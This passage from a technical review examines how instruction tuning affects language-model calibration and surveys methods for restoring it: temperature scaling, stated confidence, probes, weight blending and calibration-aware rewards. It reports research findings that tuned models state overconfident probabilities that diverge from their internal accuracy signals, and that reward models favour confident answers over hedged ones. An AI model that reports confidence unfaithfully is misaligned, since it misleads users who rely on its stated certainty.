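In the later paper *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a temperature chosen on one dataset often fails on another, so no single value calibrates a model well across subjects. They suggest that one number may be too crude, that the temperature may overfit the questions used to choose it, or that some models have no temperature that works everywhere. For example, if tuning had squared a model's odds in history and raised them to the fourth power in chemistry, the model would need a temperature of 2 for history and 4 for chemistry.

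Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already addressed this unevenness in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* by predicting a separate temperature for each token. They report calibration improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Their method is useful in practice, but it is a weaker test of whether the output probabilities kept the information, because it uses features of each token to set the temperature and so relies partly on the model's internal state, not just its output.

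### Why a gap of 14 nats is too large to rescale

Jang and colleagues found a far more severe distortion in GPT-4o, a tuned OpenAI model. When they told it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between them, measured in nats. For this prompt, the difference between A and B was more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one.

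A 70/30 split needs a gap of only ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 nats. The temperature that would shrink 14 nats to 0.85 is

$$T = \frac{14}{0.85} \approx 16.5$$

or about 17 with the exact gap of 14.75. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, which would still leave odds of more than 1,000 to 1.

Even without that limit, such a temperature would ruin the text, because it flattens the probabilities of all tokens, not just A and B. Suppose 50,000 irrelevant tokens are each 30 nats below A. At a temperature of 1, they have almost no chance of appearing. At 17, each has about a sixth of A's weight, so together they outweigh A by more than 8,000 to one.

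No single temperature would work for the other prompts either. When Jang and colleagues asked for three answers in the proportions 50/30/20, the gap between the top two was 3.75 nats, which would take a temperature of about 7 to correct. When they asked for an even split between 1 and 5, the gap was 9.21 nats, and no finite temperature can turn unequal logits into equal probabilities.

The instruction caused much of the gap in the 70/30 case. A led by 6.5 nats without it and by more than twice that with it. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, GPT-4o switched to B in all 200 calls. The model was using the percentages, but only to choose its answer. Models behaved the same way in the genetics problem. A logit gap of 14 nats therefore measures how strongly the model favors its reply, and need not measure its estimate of how likely anything is.

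### Asking for a confidence

The model may still be able to report its uncertainty even if its samples no longer reflect it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration*, using about 2,800 questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA. They measured sampled confidence as the share of 10 samples that gave the most common answer. For stated confidence, the most successful prompts asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers took the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the calibration error for sampled confidence, then for stated confidence when the prompt asked for four guesses.

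| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.054 | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.451 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.041 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.445 → 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.409 → 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0.151 → 0.069 | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.405 → 0.231 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in every case, often by half or more. Asking for only one guess helped less. On SciQ, for example, GPT-4's error was 0.201 with one guess and 0.056 with four. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before judging.

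A lower calibration error doesn't mean that the stated confidences contained more information, because they might just have been lower overall. We can check by rescaling the sampled and stated confidences with the best temperature for each dataset and comparing their Brier scores. For GPT-4, the scores were then almost equal on TriviaQA (0.077 sampled, 0.081 stated) and SciQ (0.186 and 0.185). On these two datasets, asking the model for its confidence had mostly corrected the overall level, which temperature scaling could also do. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence was still much better after rescaling (0.362 sampled, 0.245 stated). The comparison is rough because the prompts also changed some of the answers, but it suggests that asking recovers extra information mainly on questions with a popular but false answer.

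The results for Llama-2-70B-chat were less consistent. On TriviaQA, its stated confidence had less than half the calibration error of its sampled confidence, but was a less reliable guide to which answers were most likely to be right.

The comparison was also biased against sampling. Tian and colleagues chose the most common answer and measured its share in the same 10 samples, so their figures have the upward bias described earlier, which is larger with 10 samples than with 50. Wang and colleagues avoided this bias and usually found answer frequency better calibrated than stated confidence in newer commercial models. Asking a model for its confidence is therefore not a reliable way to recover the uncertainty that sampling no longer shows, though it worked well for some models in 2023.

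Asking a model whether a particular answer is true has given similar results. Kadavath and colleagues showed large base models one of their own answers and measured the probability they gave to "True". This probability was reasonably calibrated when the prompt included a few worked examples. When Tian and colleagues tried a version of the method on ChatGPT, the method had a higher error than sampled confidence on all three datasets. The two studies used different models and prompts, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

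A model can also express uncertainty through its wording, but reward models can discourage hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Language models still favored emphatic phrases over hedges at the maximum sampling temperature. Rescaling can therefore make a model's probabilities better calibrated without making its wording less confident.

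### Describing a distribution

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o two kinds of task with the same five target distributions, including a fair coin, a 70/30 split and an even choice among five numbers. In one, the model had to give a single draw from the distribution per call. In the other, it had to describe the distribution in one reply, by listing either 20 draws or a probability for each option.

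The single answers missed the targets by an average total variation distance of 0.52. None of the seven prompt changes tested, such as telling the model about its bias, showing it 20 sample draws or asking it to reason step by step, brought the distance below 0.43. The descriptions were off by only 0.03.

With one of the failed prompts, GPT-4o had to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. It applied the rule correctly every time, but all its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

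Jang and colleagues conclude that the model knows the distribution but can't sample from it. But the prompt stated the probabilities, so a model asked for a 70/30 split could copy 0.7 and 0.3 from it, and could work out a list of 14 As and 6 Bs with simple arithmetic. The lists came out in nearly the same order each time, so the model was constructing them to fit the proportions rather than making 20 draws. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could already describe the targets fairly well before tuning. Like the earlier tests with stated odds, these results can't show that a model has kept probabilities of its own.

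The paper's survey experiment is better evidence, because the prompts did not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. To simulate the public by sampling, they wrote profiles of 100 people, giving race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had the model answer each question once as each person. To get a description, they asked the model for the population's distribution of answers. The table shows the average total variation distance from Pew's results. The middle column comes from sampling with varied prompts, explained below.

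| Model | Sampling | Sampling with varied prompts | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

GPT-4o's description was about twice as accurate as its simulated public, though its distance of 0.22 means that 22% of the probability was still on the wrong answers. The simulated people hardly varied their answers. When the researchers repeated some questions 50 times with the same simulated person, 57% of the combinations of person and question gave the same answer every time. Simulating people who matched each survey's actual respondents didn't help (the distance was 0.48). Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described least accurately, its description was closer to Pew's results than its simulated public was, at 0.34 against 0.49.

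For the middle column, the researchers varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the question from call to call. This moved the combined answers closer to Pew's results and, in the two models where they could make the comparison, closer to the distribution the model gave when asked for a description. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. So some of the spread missing under a fixed prompt reappears when the prompt varies, as one would expect if tuning had turned a range of possible answers into one answer per prompt.

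Still, GPT-4o could have learned from published polls what share of Americans support a policy, like any other fact, and it can report that share correctly without being uncertain about anything. Jang and colleagues also didn't test base models on the survey questions, so their results can't show whether tuning made the descriptions better or worse. The results do show that the poor sampling wasn't due to ignorance of public opinion.

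A model's description of a distribution may also be wrong without any sign of doubt. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for the probabilities that a traveller would choose each of 300 US airports. Each model's top choices settled quickly when the researchers repeated the question, but different models gave very different distributions. Even within the Llama family, models of different sizes picked the same five most likely airports in fewer than 13% of cases. The models can't all be right about the same travellers, so one that gives the same description every time may be repeating an error. Verbalized sampling relies on the same kind of request, so it has the same limitation.

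Newer models vary in how badly they sample. When Jang and colleagues asked for a 70/30 split, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the more likely answer every time, while GPT-5.4 gave it 77% of the time, which is fairly close. GPT-5.4 did worse on other targets. For instance, when asked to choose evenly among five numbers, it chose one of them in 46% of calls.

### Undoing part of the tuning

Several stages of training seem to contribute to the sampling error. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, Jang and colleagues measured an average distance from the targets of 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. DPO added about as much error as SFT did, though, as with Olmo 3, the figures don't show what DPO would do to a base model. More training does not always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining, largely on code,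 had an error of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203, while the instruct version's was 0.540.

Comparing the base and instruct models has a weakness, because the base models saw three worked examples and the instruct models got an ordinary chat prompt. Jang and colleagues removed this difference by changing only the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to get the tuning update, then added a fraction $\alpha$ of the update back to the base model:

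$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\mathrm{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned model, and $\alpha = 1.25$ goes a quarter further in the same direction. All versions received the same prompt with worked examples.

| Share of the update applied | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
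| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to instruct | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

When both models got the same prompt, the gap between Qwen2.5 and its instruct version was 0.26 instead of 0.34, so the chat format accounts for roughly a quarter of the original difference and the weights for the rest. The error rises steadily as more of the Qwen2.5 update is applied, so removing half of the update recovers much of the base model's ability to sample. The OLMo-2 row covers only SFT, and Qwen2.5's update combines several stages, so neither row isolates the effect of preference training.

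The same approach can improve calibration on facts. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended the base and instruct versions of Google's Gemma-3 models in different proportions. The best blend roughly matched or beat the accuracy of the better original and recovered a substantial part of the calibration lost in tuning. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses such blends as a baseline for its own training method.

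Developers can regain some calibration without giving up all the benefits of tuning by blending the tuned model's weights with the base model's. But this is weak evidence that the uncertainty survived in the tuned model, because it could come from the base model's weights. An exact copy of the base model would pass the same test, even if the tuned model had lost all of its calibrated uncertainty.

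### Reading the activations

A probe avoids this problem by examining the tuned model as it is. The simplest kind applies a set of weights $w$ to the activations $h$ at one layer and adds a constant $b$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ to fit the model's right and wrong answers on one set of questions, then test the probe on another.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, used probes to test whether training a model to reason step by step erases its uncertainty. They also measured calibration on TriviaQA, using 10 samples per question.

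| Reasoning model | Training | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT only | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SFT only | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Calibration got worse after either kind of training alone but improved in the one model in the table that had both. That model's developer used different data from the others, so the combination may not explain the improvement. The reinforcement learning used automatic checks, not human preferences.

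Yao and colleagues report that the probes followed the same pattern, getting worse after SFT or reinforcement learning alone and better after both. They infer that the one-stage models had partly lost their uncertainty even internally. This would be the most direct evidence for a loss of knowledge, but the reported probe accuracies appear to be wrong. Nine of the ten are identical to the same models' accuracy at answering TriviaQA questions. For example, one model answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, and its probe is also listed as 15.5% accurate at predicting whether the model was right. Predicting "wrong" every time would have been 84.5% accurate. The table seems to repeat the models' question-answering results, so we can't use it to judge what the probes found.

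Probe results in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) suggest the opposite. The study tested two general-purpose GLM models and a version of Qwen3-8B that its developer had trained with automatically checked rewards to forecast news events. The probes read each model's activations while it worked on a forecast, and the model stated a probability at the end.

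| Model | Calibration error, stated → probe | AUROC, stated → probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 → 0.044 | 0.758 → 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 → 0.054 | 0.669 → 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 → 0.102 | 0.691 → 0.783 |

The probe halved the calibration error but was no better than the forecaster's stated probabilities at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. The stated probabilities were too high; forecasts given a probability of 93%, for example, were right 70% of the time. The probe had learned the correct level from thousands of known outcomes, an advantage the stated probabilities lacked.

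For the GLM models, the probes also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated numbers did, so they used information missing from those numbers. Some of that advantage came from cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability. Without those cases, the advantage was still clear for GLM-4.5-Air but could have been due to chance for GLM-4.7-Flash.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found a similar advantage in five open tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On factual questions, the best probes had a calibration error 0.17 lower and an AUROC 0.10 higher than the confidence the models stated after answering. The differences were about as large on logic but smaller on mathematics, at 0.06 and 0.07 respectively.

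### What a successful probe can show

A probe can be accurate without detecting any self-knowledge. Suppose a model answers 80% of history questions and 40% of chemistry questions correctly, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A classifier that recognises only the subject, and assigns 80% or 40% accordingly, is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.71, not far below the probes in the table. Ghosh and colleagues found that the words of a question often predict whether the model will answer correctly as well as a probe does, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

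Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from a prompt, or added a misleading one, while leaving the question unchanged. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability in 84% of cases. It did so in 79% of the cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. These results are harder to explain by the type of question alone, so the probe must also respond to the evidence for a forecast.

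Even then, a tuned model may choose its words without using the accuracy estimate that the probe reads. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found signs of a gap between internal accuracy estimates and stated confidence in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. A single direction in the activations tracked how often the model answered a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80, and another direction tracked the confidence it stated. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Since this was a base model, such a gap can exist before any tuning.

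To find out which signals affect the output, researchers have to change the activations. When Miao and Ungar added or subtracted the stated-confidence direction, the models' reported confidence rose or fell accordingly. Directions taken from base models also worked in their tuned versions. Steering moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average stated confidence from its normal 88% to as low as 11% or as high as 96%. Miao and Ungar suggest that tuned models have kept the confidence signal but don't report it faithfully. However, the direction they transferred controls *stated* confidence, so its effect on a tuned model doesn't show that the separate signal for accuracy survived.

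The researchers also used a probe to estimate how likely the model was to solve each problem, and pushed its stated confidence towards that estimate. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral-7B, and also lowered it in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The information inside the models was therefore good enough to produce accurate confidence statements, but it took an outside intervention to make them use it.

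These probes estimate whether the model's answer is right, but not how probable the other answers are, which a doctor would need to know to decide whether to test for a kidney stone. Sarfati and colleagues looked for those probabilities in a larger forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, by making it answer immediately, without reasoning. The model then assigned probability to plausible alternatives that never appeared in 50 ordinary samples. Reasoning made the leading answer more dominant on 67% of questions. So some of the spread over rival answers was still in the output probabilities, and reasoning hid it. But when the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing from the alternatives too.

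### Hidden or lost?

The clearest cases of a model keeping information but failing to express it are in random choice. A model that reads "70% A", works out that A is the likelier option and then always answers A still has all the information it needed. Most of what sampling misses about public opinion is also a failure of expression, since the same models describe the population much better than they simulate it. Dierking and colleagues' recognition training is consistent with this, because it quickly restored models' ability to argue for a view they had stopped giving.

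For confidence in factual answers, the evidence shows only that tuned models contain usable information about when they are likely to be wrong, and that their replies often leave some of it out. We don't know how much of the base model's information survives tuning. For example, an AUROC of 0.77 for a probe on a tuned model could mean that all of it survived, if a probe on the base model would also score 0.77, or that much of it was lost, if the base model's probe would score 0.90. Of these studies, only the one by Yao and colleagues reports that comparison.

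Knowledge is most likely to have been lost where tuning changed which answer is most probable. The tuned models in Huang, Li and colleagues' tests of factual recall were less accurate than their base models, and preference training made right answers rarer on TruthfulQA. The weights could still contain the right answers, and a different prompt might retrieve them. Tuning is most likely to have rearranged the probabilities of the less favoured answers, which have also been tested the least.

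A direct test would use a model whose developer has released every training stage. Researchers could record how often the base model gives each answer to a set of questions, including the less common answers, and train a probe at each stage to predict those frequencies. A classifier given only the question text would show how much the probes could have learned without the model. If the probe trained after DPO did as well as the one trained before it, and clearly better than the classifier, the base model's uncertainty would still be recoverable.

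## Can training restore calibrated confidence about facts?

Even if tuning has destroyed some of the base model's uncertainty, further training might make the model calibrated again. This requires a reward that depends on the model's confidence, but the usual rewards either don't depend on it or are higher for overconfident answers.

### Rewards that make honest confidence pay

If a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one averages 0.7, whether the model reports 100% confidence, 70% or none.

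A penalty based on the Brier score depends on what the model reports. Reporting 1 costs nothing when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.30. Reporting 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general, if the true chance is $p$ and the model reports $q$, the average cost is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when $q = p$. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true probability gives the best average score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. For example, penalizing the absolute difference between confidence and outcome rewards exaggeration. If the true probability is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.30 for reporting 1 and 0.42 for reporting 0.7.

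### Reward models that favour confidence

The learned reward in RLHF can encourage overconfidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They made two copies of the same response and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the response was the worse one of its pair. Adding a high score to the worse response and a low score to the better one also made the models choose the worse response much more often.

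Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C keeps the reward model but gives it the response without its confidence score. It then compares the resulting reward $\hat{r}$ with a running average $\bar{r}$ and adjusts it using the stated confidence $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

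$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

If the average reward is 1, a response with a reward of 1.5 ends up with 1.9 at 90% confidence and 1.1 at 10%. A response with a reward of 0.5 ends up with 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
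| SFT, then ordinary RLHF | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| SFT, then PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| SFT, then PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

PPO-C greatly reduced the calibration error but barely changed the AUROC, so it mostly lowered the model's confidence without improving how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary RLHF also had a lower calibration error than SFT in this comparison, as it did in 9 of the 12 comparisons for this model. The evidence that the reward models are biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that this bias harms calibration.

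Neither correction is a proper scoring rule. In PPO-C the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so whenever a response is expected to score above the average, the model maximizes its reward by stating full confidence. Both methods also rely on the reward model's quality score, whereas later methods check whether the answer is true.

### Scoring stated confidence against the truth

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it and then state a confidence $q$. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives the reward

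$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model could avoid the penalty entirely by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with zero confidence, but that earns 0. A calibrated answer with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so the likeliest answer always pays best. The logarithmic score is also proper but would not be safe here. With it, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than a deliberate mistake.

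Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
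|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. It also improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks, though the calibration error there was still large, at 0.21. Its calibration on HotpotQA was nearly perfect, but that looks less impressive given its Brier score of 0.21, because stating 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.24.

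The RLVR model gave its answer tokens probabilities that were much too high, but on HotpotQA these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69). Ordinary training had therefore left useful information in the output. On the other datasets, RLCR's stated confidence did better (0.68 against 0.60).

RLCR taught the model to report its confidence accurately rather than restoring an ability it had lost. The base model was already badly calibrated when asked to state its confidence, although base models are often well calibrated when researchers sample their answers.

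In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the RLCR reward, which gives $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. On factual questions, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The model's internal representations changed little, except that they were more clearly ordered by confidence at the point where the model states the number. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had.

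RLCR does not bring back varied answers. The most likely answer always has the highest expected reward, so a model that gives Canberra a 70% chance of being correct should answer "Canberra" every time and state 70% confidence.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can estimate its chance of solving a problem before it starts, or the chance that its answer is correct after it finishes. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains both estimates with a Brier penalty but uses a different target for each. If a model solves a problem in 6 of 8 attempts, the target for the first estimate is 0.75 on every attempt. The target for the second is 1 on the six successful attempts and 0 on the other two.

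They trained all the methods on mathematics problems under the same conditions. The table gives the calibration error for the 7-billion-parameter model, using the estimate made after reasoning, with accuracy in brackets.

| Test | RLVR | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 0.211 (78.9%) | 0.092 (78.6%) | 0.028 (78.0%) |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.609 (38.6%) | 0.149 (38.7%) | 0.093 (38.2%) |
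| TriviaQA | 0.317 (64.5%) | 0.161 (63.6%) | 0.082 (63.0%) |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 (4.9%) | 0.546 (4.9%) | 0.296 (5.0%) |

The mathematics results make the models look somewhat better than they are because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report. They didn't use the other three tests to choose versions, so the results on those tests are better evidence. On SimpleQA, the CALIBER model was right 5% of the time, but its average stated confidence could have been as high as 35%. Even the best-calibrated model in the table was therefore badly overconfident about obscure facts.

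With a 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's advantage over RLCR almost disappeared on mathematics (0.022 against 0.029) but remained large on GPQA (0.025 against 0.130). When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, calibration got worse on all three unfamiliar tests at both model sizes. This supports their view that each estimate's target should match the information available to the model when it makes the estimate.

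One rival method had the model state its confidence only before reasoning. The larger model trained this way reached a calibration error of 0.023 on mathematics, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, because it had learned to state roughly its average accuracy on every question.

### Learning from events that have happened

Forecasting suits scoring rules because nobody knows the answer when the model predicts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and on similar machine-generated questions. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, and its reward was the negative Brier score. All 1,265 test questions came after the last training event had been settled.

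| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger model that was already ageing by 2026, but remained well behind the market.

Training with a proper scoring rule can still fail to produce calibrated forecasts if the training algorithm distorts the scores. Ordinary GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. When Turtel and colleagues used it, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. After they removed the division, 7.9% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

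Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the problem in *ALPHABET*. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and a group of forecasts clusters around 90%. If the event happens, all the forecasts score well and their scores differ little. If it doesn't, the same small differences between forecasts produce score differences about nine times as large. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation removes this contrast, so the rare failures count for about a ninth of what they should. This raises the training target from odds of 9 to 1 (90%) to 81 to 1 (98.8%). As the forecasts move towards this target, it becomes more extreme, so they drift towards certainty.

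Ye and colleagues left out the division and trained an agent that searches for its own evidence. It forecasts each event on several dates before the outcome is known and gives a probability for every possible outcome. On 230 later events, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score, here summed over all outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. On FutureX, a second benchmark, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9% and the Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. The Brier score depends on both calibration and knowledge of events, and some of the improvement came from finding better evidence.

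### Changing the answer probabilities

The methods so far train a number that the model reports. Other methods change the probabilities of the answers themselves.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of preference collapse to multiple-choice questions, where a tuned model favours one option too strongly whether or not that option is right. They define a critical accuracy, the highest accuracy a model of a given kind can reach with zero calibration error. They argue that calibration can be repaired without losing accuracy below that level, but that some calibration error must remain above it.

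Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows where this threshold lies for any real model. The limit also can't apply to corrections made outside the model to its confidence in the favoured answer. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, one can relabel their confidence as 75% without changing the answers, however accurate the model is.

Their main method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains a tuned model to answer 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letter. Adding a penalty for calibration error made little difference, so the reported version omits it and is ordinary SFT on correct answers. The table compares each model before and after CFT. The training data did not include ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

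| Model | Calibration error, training subjects | Accuracy, training subjects | Calibration error, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 → 0.024 | 62.3% → 64.1% | 0.121 → 0.069 | 78.1% → 80.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 → 0.038 | 43.4% → 44.8% | 0.085 → 0.033 | 52.3% → 61.7% |
| Olmo-2-7B | 0.156 → 0.054 | 62.1% → 66.1% | 0.133 → 0.023 | 66.4% → 70.9% |
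| Mistral-7B | 0.201 → 0.065 | 63.3% → 65.1% | 0.132 → 0.042 | 75.7% → 78.6% |

A second version adds the calibration penalty and also trains the model to predict the question text. It raised Llama's accuracy on the training subjects to 83.4%, with a calibration error of 0.090.

Jin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CFT, got much worse results with it on the same four models. Its calibration error was about 0.24 for every model, even on questions like those in training. Accuracy rose more than in the original experiments, so the training may have fitted the questions too closely. One would expect SFT to harm calibration in that case.

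Their own method, CALM, replaces the single temperature with a separate multiplier and offset for every token in the vocabulary. It adjusts the multipliers and offsets to spread out the model's predictions on held-out questions, while training the weights to keep predicting the training answers. The next table shows calibration error on multiple-choice questions after training on Alpaca's general instructions.

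| Model | Before | Single temperature | CFT | CALM | Accuracy, before → CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 66.8% → 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 44.7% → 45.0% |
| Olmo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 59.7% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 59.8% → 51.6% |

CALM did better than a single temperature on three of the four models, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy by about eight points. When training and test questions came from the same source, a single temperature had a lower error than CALM on all four models. A developer who knows which questions a model will be given may therefore need only a single temperature.

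Jin and colleagues also trained on one set of open-ended questions and measured sampled confidence on another. CALM reduced the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067, so it can improve calibration for sampled answers as well as for probabilities over listed options.

### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that models trained with RLCR can state different confidences for the same answer. Their alternative, CSR, compares the meanings of several sampled answers instead of having the model state a confidence. In addition to the usual reward for being right, it rewards right answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing.

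Suppose a model correctly answers Canberra in five of eight samples, but answers Sydney in two and Melbourne in one. Each Canberra sample agrees with four of the other seven and earns an agreement reward of 4/7. Each Sydney sample disagrees with six of the other seven and earns 6/7, while the Melbourne sample disagrees with all seven and earns 1. Among wrong answers, training therefore favours the rarer one over the more common one.

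Yu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and measured average calibration error over that dataset and three others. The error fell from 0.173 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.130 for Mistral. Every model became better calibrated on all three datasets not used in training, and its accuracy on them stayed within two points of its starting level. On HotpotQA, CSR was slightly less accurate than RLVR (27.0% against 30.8% for Llama).

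The reward makes agreement a better sign of correctness, but it does not train the model to give an answer as often as that answer is likely to be right. If an answer has a chance $t$ of being right and the model gives it with probability $p$, its average agreement reward is

$$tp + (1-t)(1-p) = (1-t) + (2t-1)p$$

This rises with $p$ whenever $t$ is above one half. A model therefore does best by always giving an answer that is 70% likely to be right, and by scattering its samples when no answer is at least 50% likely to be right. Yu and colleagues also convert the spread of answers into confidence with a formula that turns a 70/30 split into 0.54, so a low calibration error on their measure doesn't mean that each answer's share of the samples is calibrated.

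### Do the less likely answers get their probability back?

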